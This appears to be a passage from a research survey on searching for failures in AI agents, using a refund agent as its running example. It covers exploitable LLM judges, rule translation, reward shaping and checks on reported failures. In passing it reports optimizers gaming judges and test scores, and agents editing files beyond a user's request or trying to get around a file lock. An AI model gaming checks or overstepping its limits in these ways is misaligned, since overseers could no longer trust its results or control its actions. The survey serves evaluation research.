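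The study tested single requests rather than agents with tools, and its models and judges date from 2025 or earlier. Human raters marked an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A stricter definition would have further reduced the number of confirmed failures.

### Evidence from training and code selection

Other studies examine in more detail what happens when a model is optimized against a judge, but they don't involve failure searches. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on grade-school math problems, using the model's own judgments of its answers as the reward. When acting as judge, the model saw each answer but not the correct solution. After training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had prevented the model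 from reasoning at length to keep its accuracy low.

A panel of three judge models from different companies, none of them used in the training, also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass. When Zhou used the panel as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges.

Zhou's formula for the gap between the judge's results and the truth also applies to a failure search if we replace "correct answer" with "failure":

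reported failure rate − true failure rate = (1 − f)a − fm

Here f is the true failure rate, a is the share of harmless traces that the judge flags, and m is the share of true failures that it misses. The gap can't exceed 1 − f. In Zhou's experiments, the gap was small when the model was usually right, because few wrong answers were left for the judge to accept. In a search for rare failures, the gap can be large. If f is 1 in 10,000, nearly every trace is a harmless one that the judge could wrongly flag.

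The effect also appeared without training. When a model wrote 16 programs for each problem and the judge chose one, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 0.59, compared with 0.20 for a single program. The chosen programs passed hidden tests 29% of the time, about as often as single programs did (27%).

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, repeated this kind of test with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs per run, in rounds that built on the two best programs so far. Half of each program's score came from tests the search could see and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs got high scores but failed hidden tests. The winning program merged the range from 1 to 2 with the range from 3 to 4, although they don't touch.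 The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score.

Opus itself solved this task in only one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it in all three, and as a judge it gave high scores to only 4 faulty programs. How easily a search can exploit a judge may therefore depend more on the judge's grasp of the particular task than on its general ability.

Zhou and Gozel both tested a defense in which the judge writes its own answer before comparing it with the one it is assessing. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to work through the problem with the answer in front of it accepted 72% of wrong answers. Writing its own answer first reduced this to about 1%. In Gozel's range-merging task, the number of faulty programs with high scores fell to zero. But on a task the judge couldn't solve, the number rose from 37 and 41 in the two original runs to 50 and 75, because the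 search could now match the judge's mistake.

The defense suits questions with one correct answer, and R3 doesn't have one. A judge could still read the shop's policy and list the customer's options before it sees the agent's reply, but neither study tested anything like this. Gozel's experiment covered only four small programming tasks, two of which were too easy for the search to exploit. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses judges.

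Wahi reports a case from production systems in which an optimizer rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score. The judge favored certain standard phrases, and the optimizer made the agent put them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in contracts. A failure search could exploit a preference like this in reverse, by finding scenarios in which the agent leaves those phrases out.

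### Failures the judge can't see

A judge can also underrate the severity of real failures, and a search that follows its scores will move away from those failures. Wahi compared a judge's ratings of software with those of human experts, on a scale where 5 is best. One program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash under heavy use. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called its error handling defensive.

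If a judge underrated every failure by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, and the search could still find the worst traces once the tester lowered the threshold. But Wahi's judge was lenient because the code looked tidy, and leniency that depends on appearance changes the ranking. For the refund agent, a warm, fluent reply that hides the card refund could get a better rating than a curt reply that explains every option, and the search would then collect curt replies.

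Suppose a search starts with 20 scenarios for R3:

| What the agent does | Scenarios | Judge's score | Owner would object |
|---|---|---|---|
| bluntly says something false | 4 | 8 | yes |
| gives a curt but accurate answer | 12 | 3 | no |
| politely hides the card refund | 4 | 2 | yes |

If the search keeps the ten highest-scoring scenarios, it discards all four cases of the polite omission in the first round. Later rounds build on the scenarios that remain, so they may never produce it again. Random testing would keep producing it in a fifth of its runs, and anyone who read a few dozen random traces would probably notice it. A guided search can therefore be worse than random testing at finding failures that the judge can't detect.

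Wahi saw an optimizer discard correct behavior for a similar reason. A data-processing error had labeled a contract without required tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its task.

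Rewriting the rubric may not fix leniency. Over four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, limited the scores for known defects and asked for step-by-step checks, but the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above its initial 46%. Asking for the explanation before the score raised agreement to 52%. These results come from single runs on 54 sets of code. A model that Wahi had calibrated against human scores supplied the reference scores for 39 of them.

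None of these studies measured how many failures a guided search misses because its judge fails to detect them. The number could be large, since the judge that Ye and colleagues tested missed nearly half of the violations that code had detected. To measure it, people would have to read traces that the judge had passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not do this because nearly all such answers really are harmless, and reading them would have used up the study's budget.

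## Can a specification be both easy to search and faithful to intent?

The owner of a refund agent might start with a rule such as "check the customer's identity before any refund". Translating the rule into a formula makes it easy to check but can change its meaning. A rubric keeps the owner's words, but a judge must interpret them in each trace.

### How a formula drifts from the rule

R1 allows no refund until the agent has checked the customer's identity. Writing this with the "until" operator also requires the check to happen at some point, so the formula marks a conversation as a violation if the customer only asks about opening hours and leaves. Adding "or the agent never pays a refund" fixes this. The corrected formula would still pass an agent that looked up the customer, got the reply "user not found" and paid the refund anyway.

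Kamath and colleagues' formula for opening an order requires an earlier successful lookup that found the order's owner. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and zip code, but the printed formula mentions only email. Taken alone, it would block an agent that had correctly identified a customer the second way. Another policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but its formula checks only that the payment method's label contains "gift_card". Unless the payment tool rejects unknown cards, a refund to a card that doesn't exist would pass.

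### How often translations are correct

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck, because only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were correct on one benchmark. PDDL describes the objects, starting state and goal of a planning problem. To count as correct, a translation had to describe the intended task, not just be readable by software.

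*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests translations of planning problems in three toy settings: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A checker converts each translation and a reference version into graphs of objects and relations, adds the facts that the goal implies, and tests whether the graphs match. Planning software could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations and solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model trained on the task, Gemma 2 27B, described the right problem in 34.2% of its translations.

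The survey's range therefore combines results from two 2024 models. Some errors were also minor. The models often assigned types to objects, which the benchmark's versions of the block and ball problems don't use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

Newer models do much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) used the same checker on about 60 problems. GPT-4.1-mini still got only 27% to 42% right, but GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% when the prompt included a worked example. Claude Opus 4.7 got them all right after at most two rounds of repair.

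Results were worse for problems that involve time or quantities, as R2 does. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reproduced the reference version in 7% to 25% of these cases. The comparison counted a translation with the same meaning but a different structure as a mismatch, so the share with the right meaning could be much higher.

In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 informally written goals about video games and standard planning problems. Employees of their company wrote the goals, more than half of which came from people with no PDDL experience. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the vocabulary provided, so the correct response was to decline, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of those 45. A model asked to formalize R3 could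 make the same mistake and return "quote no wrong figures", which leaves out most of what "mislead" means.

Temporal logic is closer than PDDL to rules about an agent's behavior. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) collected 36 sentences that experts expected to be difficult. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used an existing benchmark for linear and signal temporal logic. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) used a logic that also describes what groups of agents can achieve.

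| Study | Translator | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues | Codex, an early code model | 44% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with 20 examples | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | T5, a small model trained on the task | about 98% |
| Aruta and colleagues | best small open model trained on the task | 84% |
| Aruta and colleagues | best commercial model with examples | 86% |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and the much smaller T5 suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors concerned the benchmark's conventions. The benchmark also contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no single formula can match both. Some sentences are themselves ambiguous. In an example from Aruta and colleagues, "Every agent can prevent a breach" can mean that each agent can prevent some breach or that there is one breach they can all prevent.

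These error rates matter less for a failure search than for a robot that has to keep translating new instructions. The owner writes R1 once and applies it to thousands of traces, so a person has time to read the formula carefully. Cosler and colleagues built a tool that shows which phrase became which part of the formula, so the user can correct one part without rewriting the rest.

### Translators that abstain

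An owner with hundreds of rules may want software to pick out the doubtful translations. Wang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Translate the instruction five times, and record the share of translations outside the largest group of equivalent formulas.
2. Have a model translate the chosen formula back into English and a judge rate its agreement with the original from 0 to 1. Subtract the rating from 1.
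3. Average the two numbers, and withhold the formula if the average is above a threshold.

If three of the five translations are equivalent and the judge's rating is 0.8, the average is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.

The threshold comes from n translations already labeled correct or wrong. It is the highest value for which (L + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where L is the number of wrong formulas it would accept and α is the risk budget. With 600 labeled translations and a budget of 10%, the threshold can accept at most 59 wrong formulas. If new instructions resemble the ones in the labeled set, on average at most 10% of them will lead to an accepted wrong formula.

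This limit is a share of all instructions, including those for which the method withholds the formula. With the limit set at 10%, the method accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic. Up to 10/34.7, or about 29%, of the accepted formulas could therefore be wrong, compared with nearly half of all GPT-5.2's translations into that logic. For linear temporal logic, where GPT-5.2 made more errors, the method accepted nothing. Agreement among repeated translations was also weak evidence of correctness, since 37.5% of the consistent translations into signal temporal logic were wrong. The method reduces the number of wrong formulas, but someone still has to read the ones it accepts.

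### What a rubric leaves to the judge

A rubric avoids the need to translate "mislead" into tool calls and numbers, but judges may understand the word differently. The studies of translation offer some evidence on this, because they also used judges to compare a formal text with the original description.

Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts by GPT-4.1-mini, which was supposed to reject unfaithful translations. It rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. The model and the sample were both small, but stronger models aren't necessarily better judges. Aruta and colleagues found that the open model Llama 3.3 70B agreed most with human experts. The strongest commercial models were the least reliable, because they rejected formulas that expressed the right meaning in different terms from the reference.

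A mistake in a formula is the same in every trace, so the owner can correct it once, whereas a judge's mistakes vary by trace and correcting one doesn't fix the others.

### A score that keeps any verdict

Ease of search and faithfulness to the owner's intent conflict when a single number has to serve both. Under STELLAR's restaurant score, for example, a Chinese restaurant can pass in place of an Italian one, because the threshold applies to the same weighted average that guides the search.

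The tester can avoid this by deciding the verdict separately. Let g be a guide that is positive and gets smaller as a passing trace comes closer to failing. Let h be a severity that is positive and gets larger for worse failures. The combined score of a trace is then:

- **g**, if the verdict is that the trace passes;
- **−h**, if the verdict is that it fails.

The score is positive exactly when the trace passes, so it is sound for that verdict. The proof requires only that g and h be positive. If the tester used the number of words in the agent's reply as the guide, the score would still be sound but useless for guiding the search. Chen and colleagues tested a constant score of ±100, which is the special case where g and h are always 100.

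For R3, the combined score might look like this:

| What the agent does | Verdict | Guide or severity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| lists both refund options at once | pass | g = 0.9 | +0.9 |
| mentions the card refund only when asked | pass | g = 0.3 | +0.3 |
| denies that a card refund exists | fail | h = 0.6 | −0.6 |

A search would build on the second conversation rather than the first, although both pass. If the owner later finds a better guide, the first two scores may change, but the same trace still fails.

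*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses a similar idea to train language models. A program checks whether each answer is correct, which determines the range its score can fall in. A reward model then sets the score within that range. According to the paper, simply blending the two signals can produce rewards that no longer match correctness. For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the reward model can add as many as 2 points for quality. A wrong answer with 1.8 points for quality would then beat a correct one with 0.3, which totals 1.3.

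### What the combined score can't fix

The construction needs a verdict on every trace. Code can provide these cheaply for R1 and R2 by reading the tool calls. For R3, suppose a careful verdict costs $0.50 and a rough guide score costs $0.01. For 10,000 traces, the verdicts would cost $5,000 and the guide scores $100. The tester could instead spend another $100 on verdicts for only the 200 traces with the worst guide scores. But the other 9,800 traces would have no verdict, so the tester would miss any failure that the guide rated as harmless.

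The verdict also has to be right, because the search will collect more of any traces that the judge wrongly fails.

A poor guide can't create false failures, but it can bias which failures the search finds. Suppose the agent breaks R3 in two ways, by misquoting a figure and by hiding an option, and each happens in 1 of 1,000 random conversations. A guide that counts wrong figures might make misquotes 50 times as common and leave hidden options as rare as before. In 1,000 traces, the tester would expect about 50 misquotes and one hidden option, and the owner might wrongly conclude that the agent hardly ever hides an option.

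Unlike a score in signal temporal logic, a combined score of +0.8 also doesn't guarantee that similar traces satisfy the specification.

Averaging the combined score over several runs can hide occasional failures, just as averaging refund margins can. It is safer to rank scenarios by the share of runs that fail and use the guide only to break ties.

### What reward shaping guarantees

Reinforcement learning has a related problem. A program that earns a reward only at its final goal learns slowly, so trainers add smaller rewards for progress. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its reward for progress had seemed reasonable, but the program rode in circles and collected the reward again and again.

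Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their setting is the Markov decision process, the model of step-by-step choices used in adaptive stress testing. The trainer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising that state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The theorem has two parts:

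- If the extra reward has this form, the best policies stay the same. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.
- If it does not have this form, there are some environments and original rewards for which the extra reward makes a worse policy look best.

The first part holds because the extra rewards cancel. Suppose a trained customer model tries to make the refund agent break a rule, and γ is 1. The potential is 0 at the start, 0.1 once the agent has found the order, 0.3 once they are discussing a refund, and 0 at the end. The extra rewards are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.3, which add up to 0. In general, the total over n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The last term depends only on the starting state, so actions cannot change it.

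The other term vanishes only if the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before, and no step follows the final state to subtract its potential. If the conversation ended with a potential of 0.3, the customer model would earn 0.3 just for bringing up a refund. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves potentials above 0 at the end, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

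The original theorem also assumes a fixed potential, but Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guidance often changes during training, for instance because new behavior stops being new. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how researchers extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time. Researchers later claimed that a new method could convert any extra reward into a safe form, but others showed that it could change the best policy.

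Reward shaping preserves the best policy for earning the original reward, so it suits a search that trains a customer model. The combined score suits a search that ranks finished conversations because it preserves the verdict on each trace. PROBE's customer model earns up to 0.30 when the booking agent first reaches a new stage. If it keeps that bonus when no violation follows, neither guarantee applies. Even when one does, a search with a limited budget may not find a failure, since a potential that preserves the best policy can still guide the search in an unhelpful direction.

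### Three guides for the refund agent

The refund agent's rules can each have their own verdict, guide and severity:

| Rule | Verdict | Guide while the trace passes | Severity once it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, identity first | code looks for a successful check of the right customer before any refund | judge rates how firmly the agent insisted on the check | dollars paid without a check |
| R2, at most $200 | code adds up the refunds | dollars left | dollars over the limit |
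| R3, no misleading | judge answers yes or no, using the full rubric | a quick rubric score, reversed so that lower is worse | value of the options the agent hid |

The guide for R1 replaces the two-turn gap between the identity check and the refund, which was not a useful measure. An agent that writes "I could make an exception" but then checks identity has come closer to a violation than one that insists on the check at once, and a judge can detect this difference. If the judge is wrong about a conversation, the search may waste some runs, but the error can't turn a proper identity check into a reported violation.

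Adding the guides together would make the search depend on the choice of units again. Suppose trace A has $2 left under R2 and a margin of 2.5 rubric points under R3, while trace B has $150 left and a margin of 0.5 points. The sums are 4.5 and 150.5, so a search for low scores would continue from A. If the tester measures refunds in hundreds of dollars, the sums become 2.52 and 2.0, and the search would continue from B even though the agent has not changed.

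Running a separate search for each rule avoids the choice of units. The search for R2 would continue from A and the search for R3 from B. This divides the budget, but the tester can still check every trace against all three rules, and so catch a violation of R3 that occurs during the search for R2.

A priority order also works without a common unit. The search compares two traces on R1 first, on R2 only if they tie, and on R3 only if they tie again. However, a finely graded guide for R1 rarely produces ties, so the search would almost never use R3. Grouping the guide scores into a few broad bands makes ties more common. For a few rules, separate searches seem simpler, and they also ensure each rule gets some of the budget.

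### Exact rules, judges or both

There is a good case for exact rules when the owner is concerned about tool calls. Companies already write many of their policies in a form that code can check. In PROBE, for example, 16 of the 20 rules are checkable. Code gives the same answer every time, and a search can't change that answer with flattery or unusual wording. The recent translation results make exact rules more attractive than they would seem from the survey's 24.8% figure, at least for simple rules that a person reviews.

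Supporters of judged descriptions can reply that an owner's intent always covers more than the formula does. An agent that pays $195 today and tells the customer to come back tomorrow for another $195 obeys R2 in both conversations. The owner could add a daily limit and then a limit per household, but each covers only a case someone has already thought of. A judge given the instruction "don't let customers get around the refund limit" could recognize a trick nobody had listed. For rules like R3, there may be no reasonable formula.

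A hybrid can use code for the verdicts it can settle and a judge for the rest. The judge can also guide the search where no margin exists. This seems the best choice for an agent with rules as mixed as these, provided the judge has no say in verdicts that code can reach. Otherwise, the judge can make results worse. Rosa and colleagues' system accepted a translation only if it passed several exact checks and the GPT-4.1-mini judge also approved, and it sent any complaints back for repair. In one set of 60 problems, the share of translations that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% during repair. The judge is a likely cause because it rejects nearly half of the faithful translations, though the exact checks may have contributed.

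The main options differ in how they help a search, how they fail and what resources they require. The last row includes probes like the Value Probes, which predict a conversation's later scores from the target's activations.

| Specification | Information for the search | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes-or-no rule | none until a run fails | omits a case the owner cares about | careful writing once, then almost nothing per trace |
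| numeric margin | distance from the limit in every run | a small margin can come from an agent that applied the limit correctly | as for a yes-or-no rule, if the trace records the quantity |
| rubric score | a noisy ranking of near misses | the judge misreads the trace or reacts to style | at least one model call per trace |
| activation probe | a prediction before the failure appears | responds to text length or writing style | access to activations and a set of scored conversations, then little per trace |

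A probe trained on a judge's scores takes little compute to run, but it should only guide the search, not give verdicts, because it can learn the judge's mistakes and add its own. A numeric margin can do both because its sign is the verdict. For R2, the owner can therefore use the dollar margin alone. The more elaborate construction is worth the trouble only for R1 and R3.

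## How can the failures a search reports be checked?

When a search reports that the refund agent broke a rule, the owner needs to know three things: whether it would happen again, whether the agent really broke the rule, and whether a better agent could have avoided it. A tester can find out in five steps:

1. Replay the scenario several times.
2. Apply exact checks wherever they exist.
3. Score the trace again with a judge that took no part in the search.
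4. Have people read a random sample of the remaining reports.
5. Ask whether the scenario is plausible and left the agent an acceptable action.

The automatic steps come first because they reduce the number of traces that people have to read.

### Replay the scenario

One run is weak evidence of what an agent usually does. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) gave 12 models 73 aircraft emergency tasks, three times each. In 30.6% of the 876 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent through 32 test cases five times. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

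Replaying a scenario shows how often it leads to the failure. The original run shouldn't count towards this rate, because the search selected it for failing. Suppose 10,000 scenarios each fail about once in 1,000 runs. A search that runs each scenario once will report about ten failures, and if the tester replays one of those scenarios ten times, all ten replays will pass with 99% probability. The agent still broke the rule in the original trace, but the replays show that this scenario rarely causes the failure, so the owner may want to start with a scenario that fails in six of ten replays.

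Reproducing a particular trace is harder because, according to *Chronicle* (2026), a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter the number of steps. *Chronicle* records every model and tool call, then reruns chosen parts with new code and takes the rest from the record. Full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times without calling a model. A developer could use partial replay to test whether a change to the payment tool would have blocked an unauthorized refund. This test can't show how often the model would ask for that refund, because the model's replies come from the record.

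### Apply exact checks

Code should decide whether a reported breach of R1 or R2 is real, even if a judge disagrees. Wahi applies the same rule to automatic edits to an agent's instructions, so a judge can't overrule a fixed check that has rejected an edit. In about 50 rounds, the fixed checks rejected or reversed 13 edits, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The tester should also check the testing software. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched a judge's verdicts for the word "CORRECT". "INCORRECT" contains that word, so the program counted every wrong answer as right. The researchers noticed the error because a small model appeared to have made no mistakes, although they had read some of its wrong answers.

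Wahi's software had a similar fault. It substituted a score of 3 whenever it couldn't read the judge's reply. An optimizer then replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, which made the replies unreadable. Because 3 was close to most of the reference scores, the judge's average error appeared to fall from 0.96 to 0.92. Adding a few traces with known verdicts to each batch would expose many faults of this kind.

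### Score the trace again with another judge

A judge that took no part in the search may not share the misreadings that the search exploited.

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the reported success rate of attacks depends on the evaluator. They used Garak, an open-source tool that sends attack prompts to a model and reports the share that succeed. They scored the same responses with Garak's default evaluators, which mostly look for keywords and patterns, and with the language model Grok-4.1. The results differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in the worst category.

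The researchers then had a third model, GPT-5.2, verify the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The default evaluators agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The defaults agreed more often than Grok-4.1 in four categories, so this check also showed which evaluators were worth replacing. Using Grok-4.1 in only the few categories where it improved agreement most raised overall agreement to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 per scan. Agreement peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements and fell slightly when Grok-4.1 replaced the defaults in all 22 categories.

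Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This margin is a worst case because they derive it from how often Grok-4.1 and the verifier disagree. Two evaluators can disagree on a third of the responses and still produce the same success rate if their disagreements cancel out.

The verifier can be wrong too. One of the researchers labeled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, the verifier counted an attack as successful and the researcher did not.

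A second judge is less useful if it has the same blind spots as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n is roughly

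n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges, ρ was 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors had been independent. The test included many questions on which people also disagree, so the figure could be higher for clear violations.

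Errors that two judges share matter most when real failures are rare. In the earlier example with 10 real failures among 100,000 traces, the judge flagged 9 of them along with about 1,000 harmless traces. Suppose a second judge also catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless traces. If its errors are independent of the first judge's, both judges flag about 8 real failures and 10 harmless traces. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, both flag about 500 harmless traces.

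Choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges were especially likely to accept wrong answers from models from their own provider. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as three Google models did. The leading models' errors overlapped much less with those of small open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.07. The small models were also much less accurate, so they seem better suited to picking out disputed traces for people to read than to deciding verdicts.

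### Have people read a random sample

Suppose 400 reported failures remain after a search's automatic checks. The owner reads 60 of them, chosen at random, and confirms every one. If 5% of the reports were false, the chance of drawing 60 real ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The owner can therefore be 95% confident that the false-failure rate is below about 5%. When every report in the sample is confirmed, dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper bound, so lowering it to 1% requires about 300 confirmed reports. If 3 of the 60 turn out to be false, the best estimate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

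The sample has to be random, because the owner would learn little about the other 340 traces from reading the 60 highest-scoring ones. A random sample can still miss a small group of similar false failures. If such a group makes up 2% of the reports, a sample of 60 has a 30% chance of missing it entirely. Sampling separately from each rule and each cluster of similar failures reduces this risk.

Readers also miss some false failures. If they recognize only 80% of them, confirming 60 reports shows only that the false-failure rate is below about 6%, and showing that it is below 5% takes about 74 confirmed reports. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar calculation for flaws in tests of AI agents. Ruling out a flaw that affects 5% of traces takes about 75 clean traces if human readers find 80%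 of cases, or 120 if an automatic scanner finds half.

Human checks of a judge work better when the person checking can't see the judge's verdict. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) used simulated users to continue real coding sessions, and three judges to detect agents that went beyond what the user wanted. A person then checked ten traces per judge without seeing the verdict or the model's name. Two of the judges agreed with that person on every trace the person could decide.

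The other judge looked for agents that changed files when the user had only asked questions. It matched the reader on seven of ten traces. Lim and Neo estimated that 55% of its reports were correct, after adjusting for how they had chosen the sample. In all three disagreements, the agent had edited only comments or documents. The reader didn't think this mattered, but the rubric prohibited any edit, so Lim and Neo considered the reader mistaken and kept the rubric. The owner of a real agent might side with the reader, in which case these reports would be false failures and the rule would need rewording.

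### Check the scenario

Adaptive stress testing can use likelihood terms to avoid far-fetched scenarios, but nobody has a reliable probability for a customer's message, so people have to judge whether a scenario is plausible. This is easier when the scenario starts from a real conversation. Lim and Neo had a judge choose the more realistic of an audit and a real coding session. It chose audits that continued real sessions 42% of the time, almost as often as it chose the sessions they continued (43%). It chose audits that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time.

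Readers can check whether the agent had an acceptable action by writing down what a good agent would do before they see what this one did. In the earlier case of the contradictory refund records, they may find that the agent had no acceptable action.

Another check is to remove the ambiguity from a scenario and run it again. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needed to edit a locked file. Three models tried to get around the lock in 87–94% of sessions, but they could have mistaken it for a fault. Lim and Neo then added an explicit rule against editing or unlocking such files. In the same 100 sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying to get around the lock entirely, while the judge still flagged Kimi K3 13 times. Since the other two models obeyed the rule, Kimi K3 presumably could have too.

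### Sample the traces that passed

Even if all 60 sampled reports are real, the judge may have missed many other failures. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 responses that a judge had labeled safe or unsafe. About 94% of the "unsafe" labels were correct, but the judge also missed 26 violations. These figures imply that it labeled about 91 responses safe, so more than a quarter of its "safe" labels were wrong.

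In the refund example, 9,600 of the 10,000 traces were not reported as failures. Suppose people read 200 of these at random and find two real failures. Each trace they read represents 48 traces, so they estimate that the search missed 96 failures. If all 400 reported failures are real, the search's checks caught 400 of about 496, or 81%. Pooling this sample with a sample of 60 reports, all real, would give 60 out of 62, or 97%. That is far too high because people read a much larger share of the reports than of the other traces. Mohl and colleagues correct for this by weighting each trace by the number it represents.

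Two failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 340 missed failures, so the share caught could be from 54% to 97%. If people had found no failures in the 200 traces, the whole group could still contain up to about 140. Reading more traces close to the threshold may turn up more failures, but a sound estimate also requires the tester to weight those traces correctly and to sample traces with low scores.

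Some passing traces are uninformative because the agent never had a chance to fail. One of Lim and Neo's scenarios was meant to tempt the agent with a colleague's login details, but in some sessions the agent never came across them.

A scenario can also pass by luck. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested the small model Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, first with five responses per prompt and then with 150. The share of unsafe responses stayed at about 7.5%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Among the prompts that had passed all five times, 16% failed at least once in the 150-response test. Some of these failures may be the judge's mistakes, since its verdicts matched a human reader's on only 80% of 200 responses and it had 150 chances per prompt to flag a safe response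 as unsafe.

Running every scenario 150 times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a model to predict which passing prompts were most likely to fail later. The tenth of prompts it ranked highest contained a quarter of the hidden failures.

Rereading or rerunning old scenarios can't reveal failures in scenarios the search never proposed. To look for those failures, the tester can add randomly drawn scenarios. The tester can also plant a known flaw in the agent, as in Bloom's test on altered models, and see whether the search finds it.

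### When two failure rates are comparable

An owner may want to know whether a new version of the agent is safer than the old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing the success rates of attacks on AI systems:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the quantities that the two rates estimate must be meaningful to compare.
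- **Measurement validity:** each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the first condition with a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack generated 392 responses per request and used the most promising one, while the second generated only one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each with no special attack, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

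A judge's errors can violate the second condition. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet it reports success rates of 60% and 46%, because it makes different mistakes on each system. On the first, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of unsuccessful ones. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%.

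To compare the old and new versions of the refund agent fairly, people would need to give each the same search budget, count failures the same way, and check the judge's errors separately for each version. Replaying only the scenarios that broke the old version would favor the new one, because the search found them by testing the old version. These conditions apply to comparing failure rates, but even one confirmed unauthorized refund is worth fixing, whatever the rate.

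If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct the reported rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

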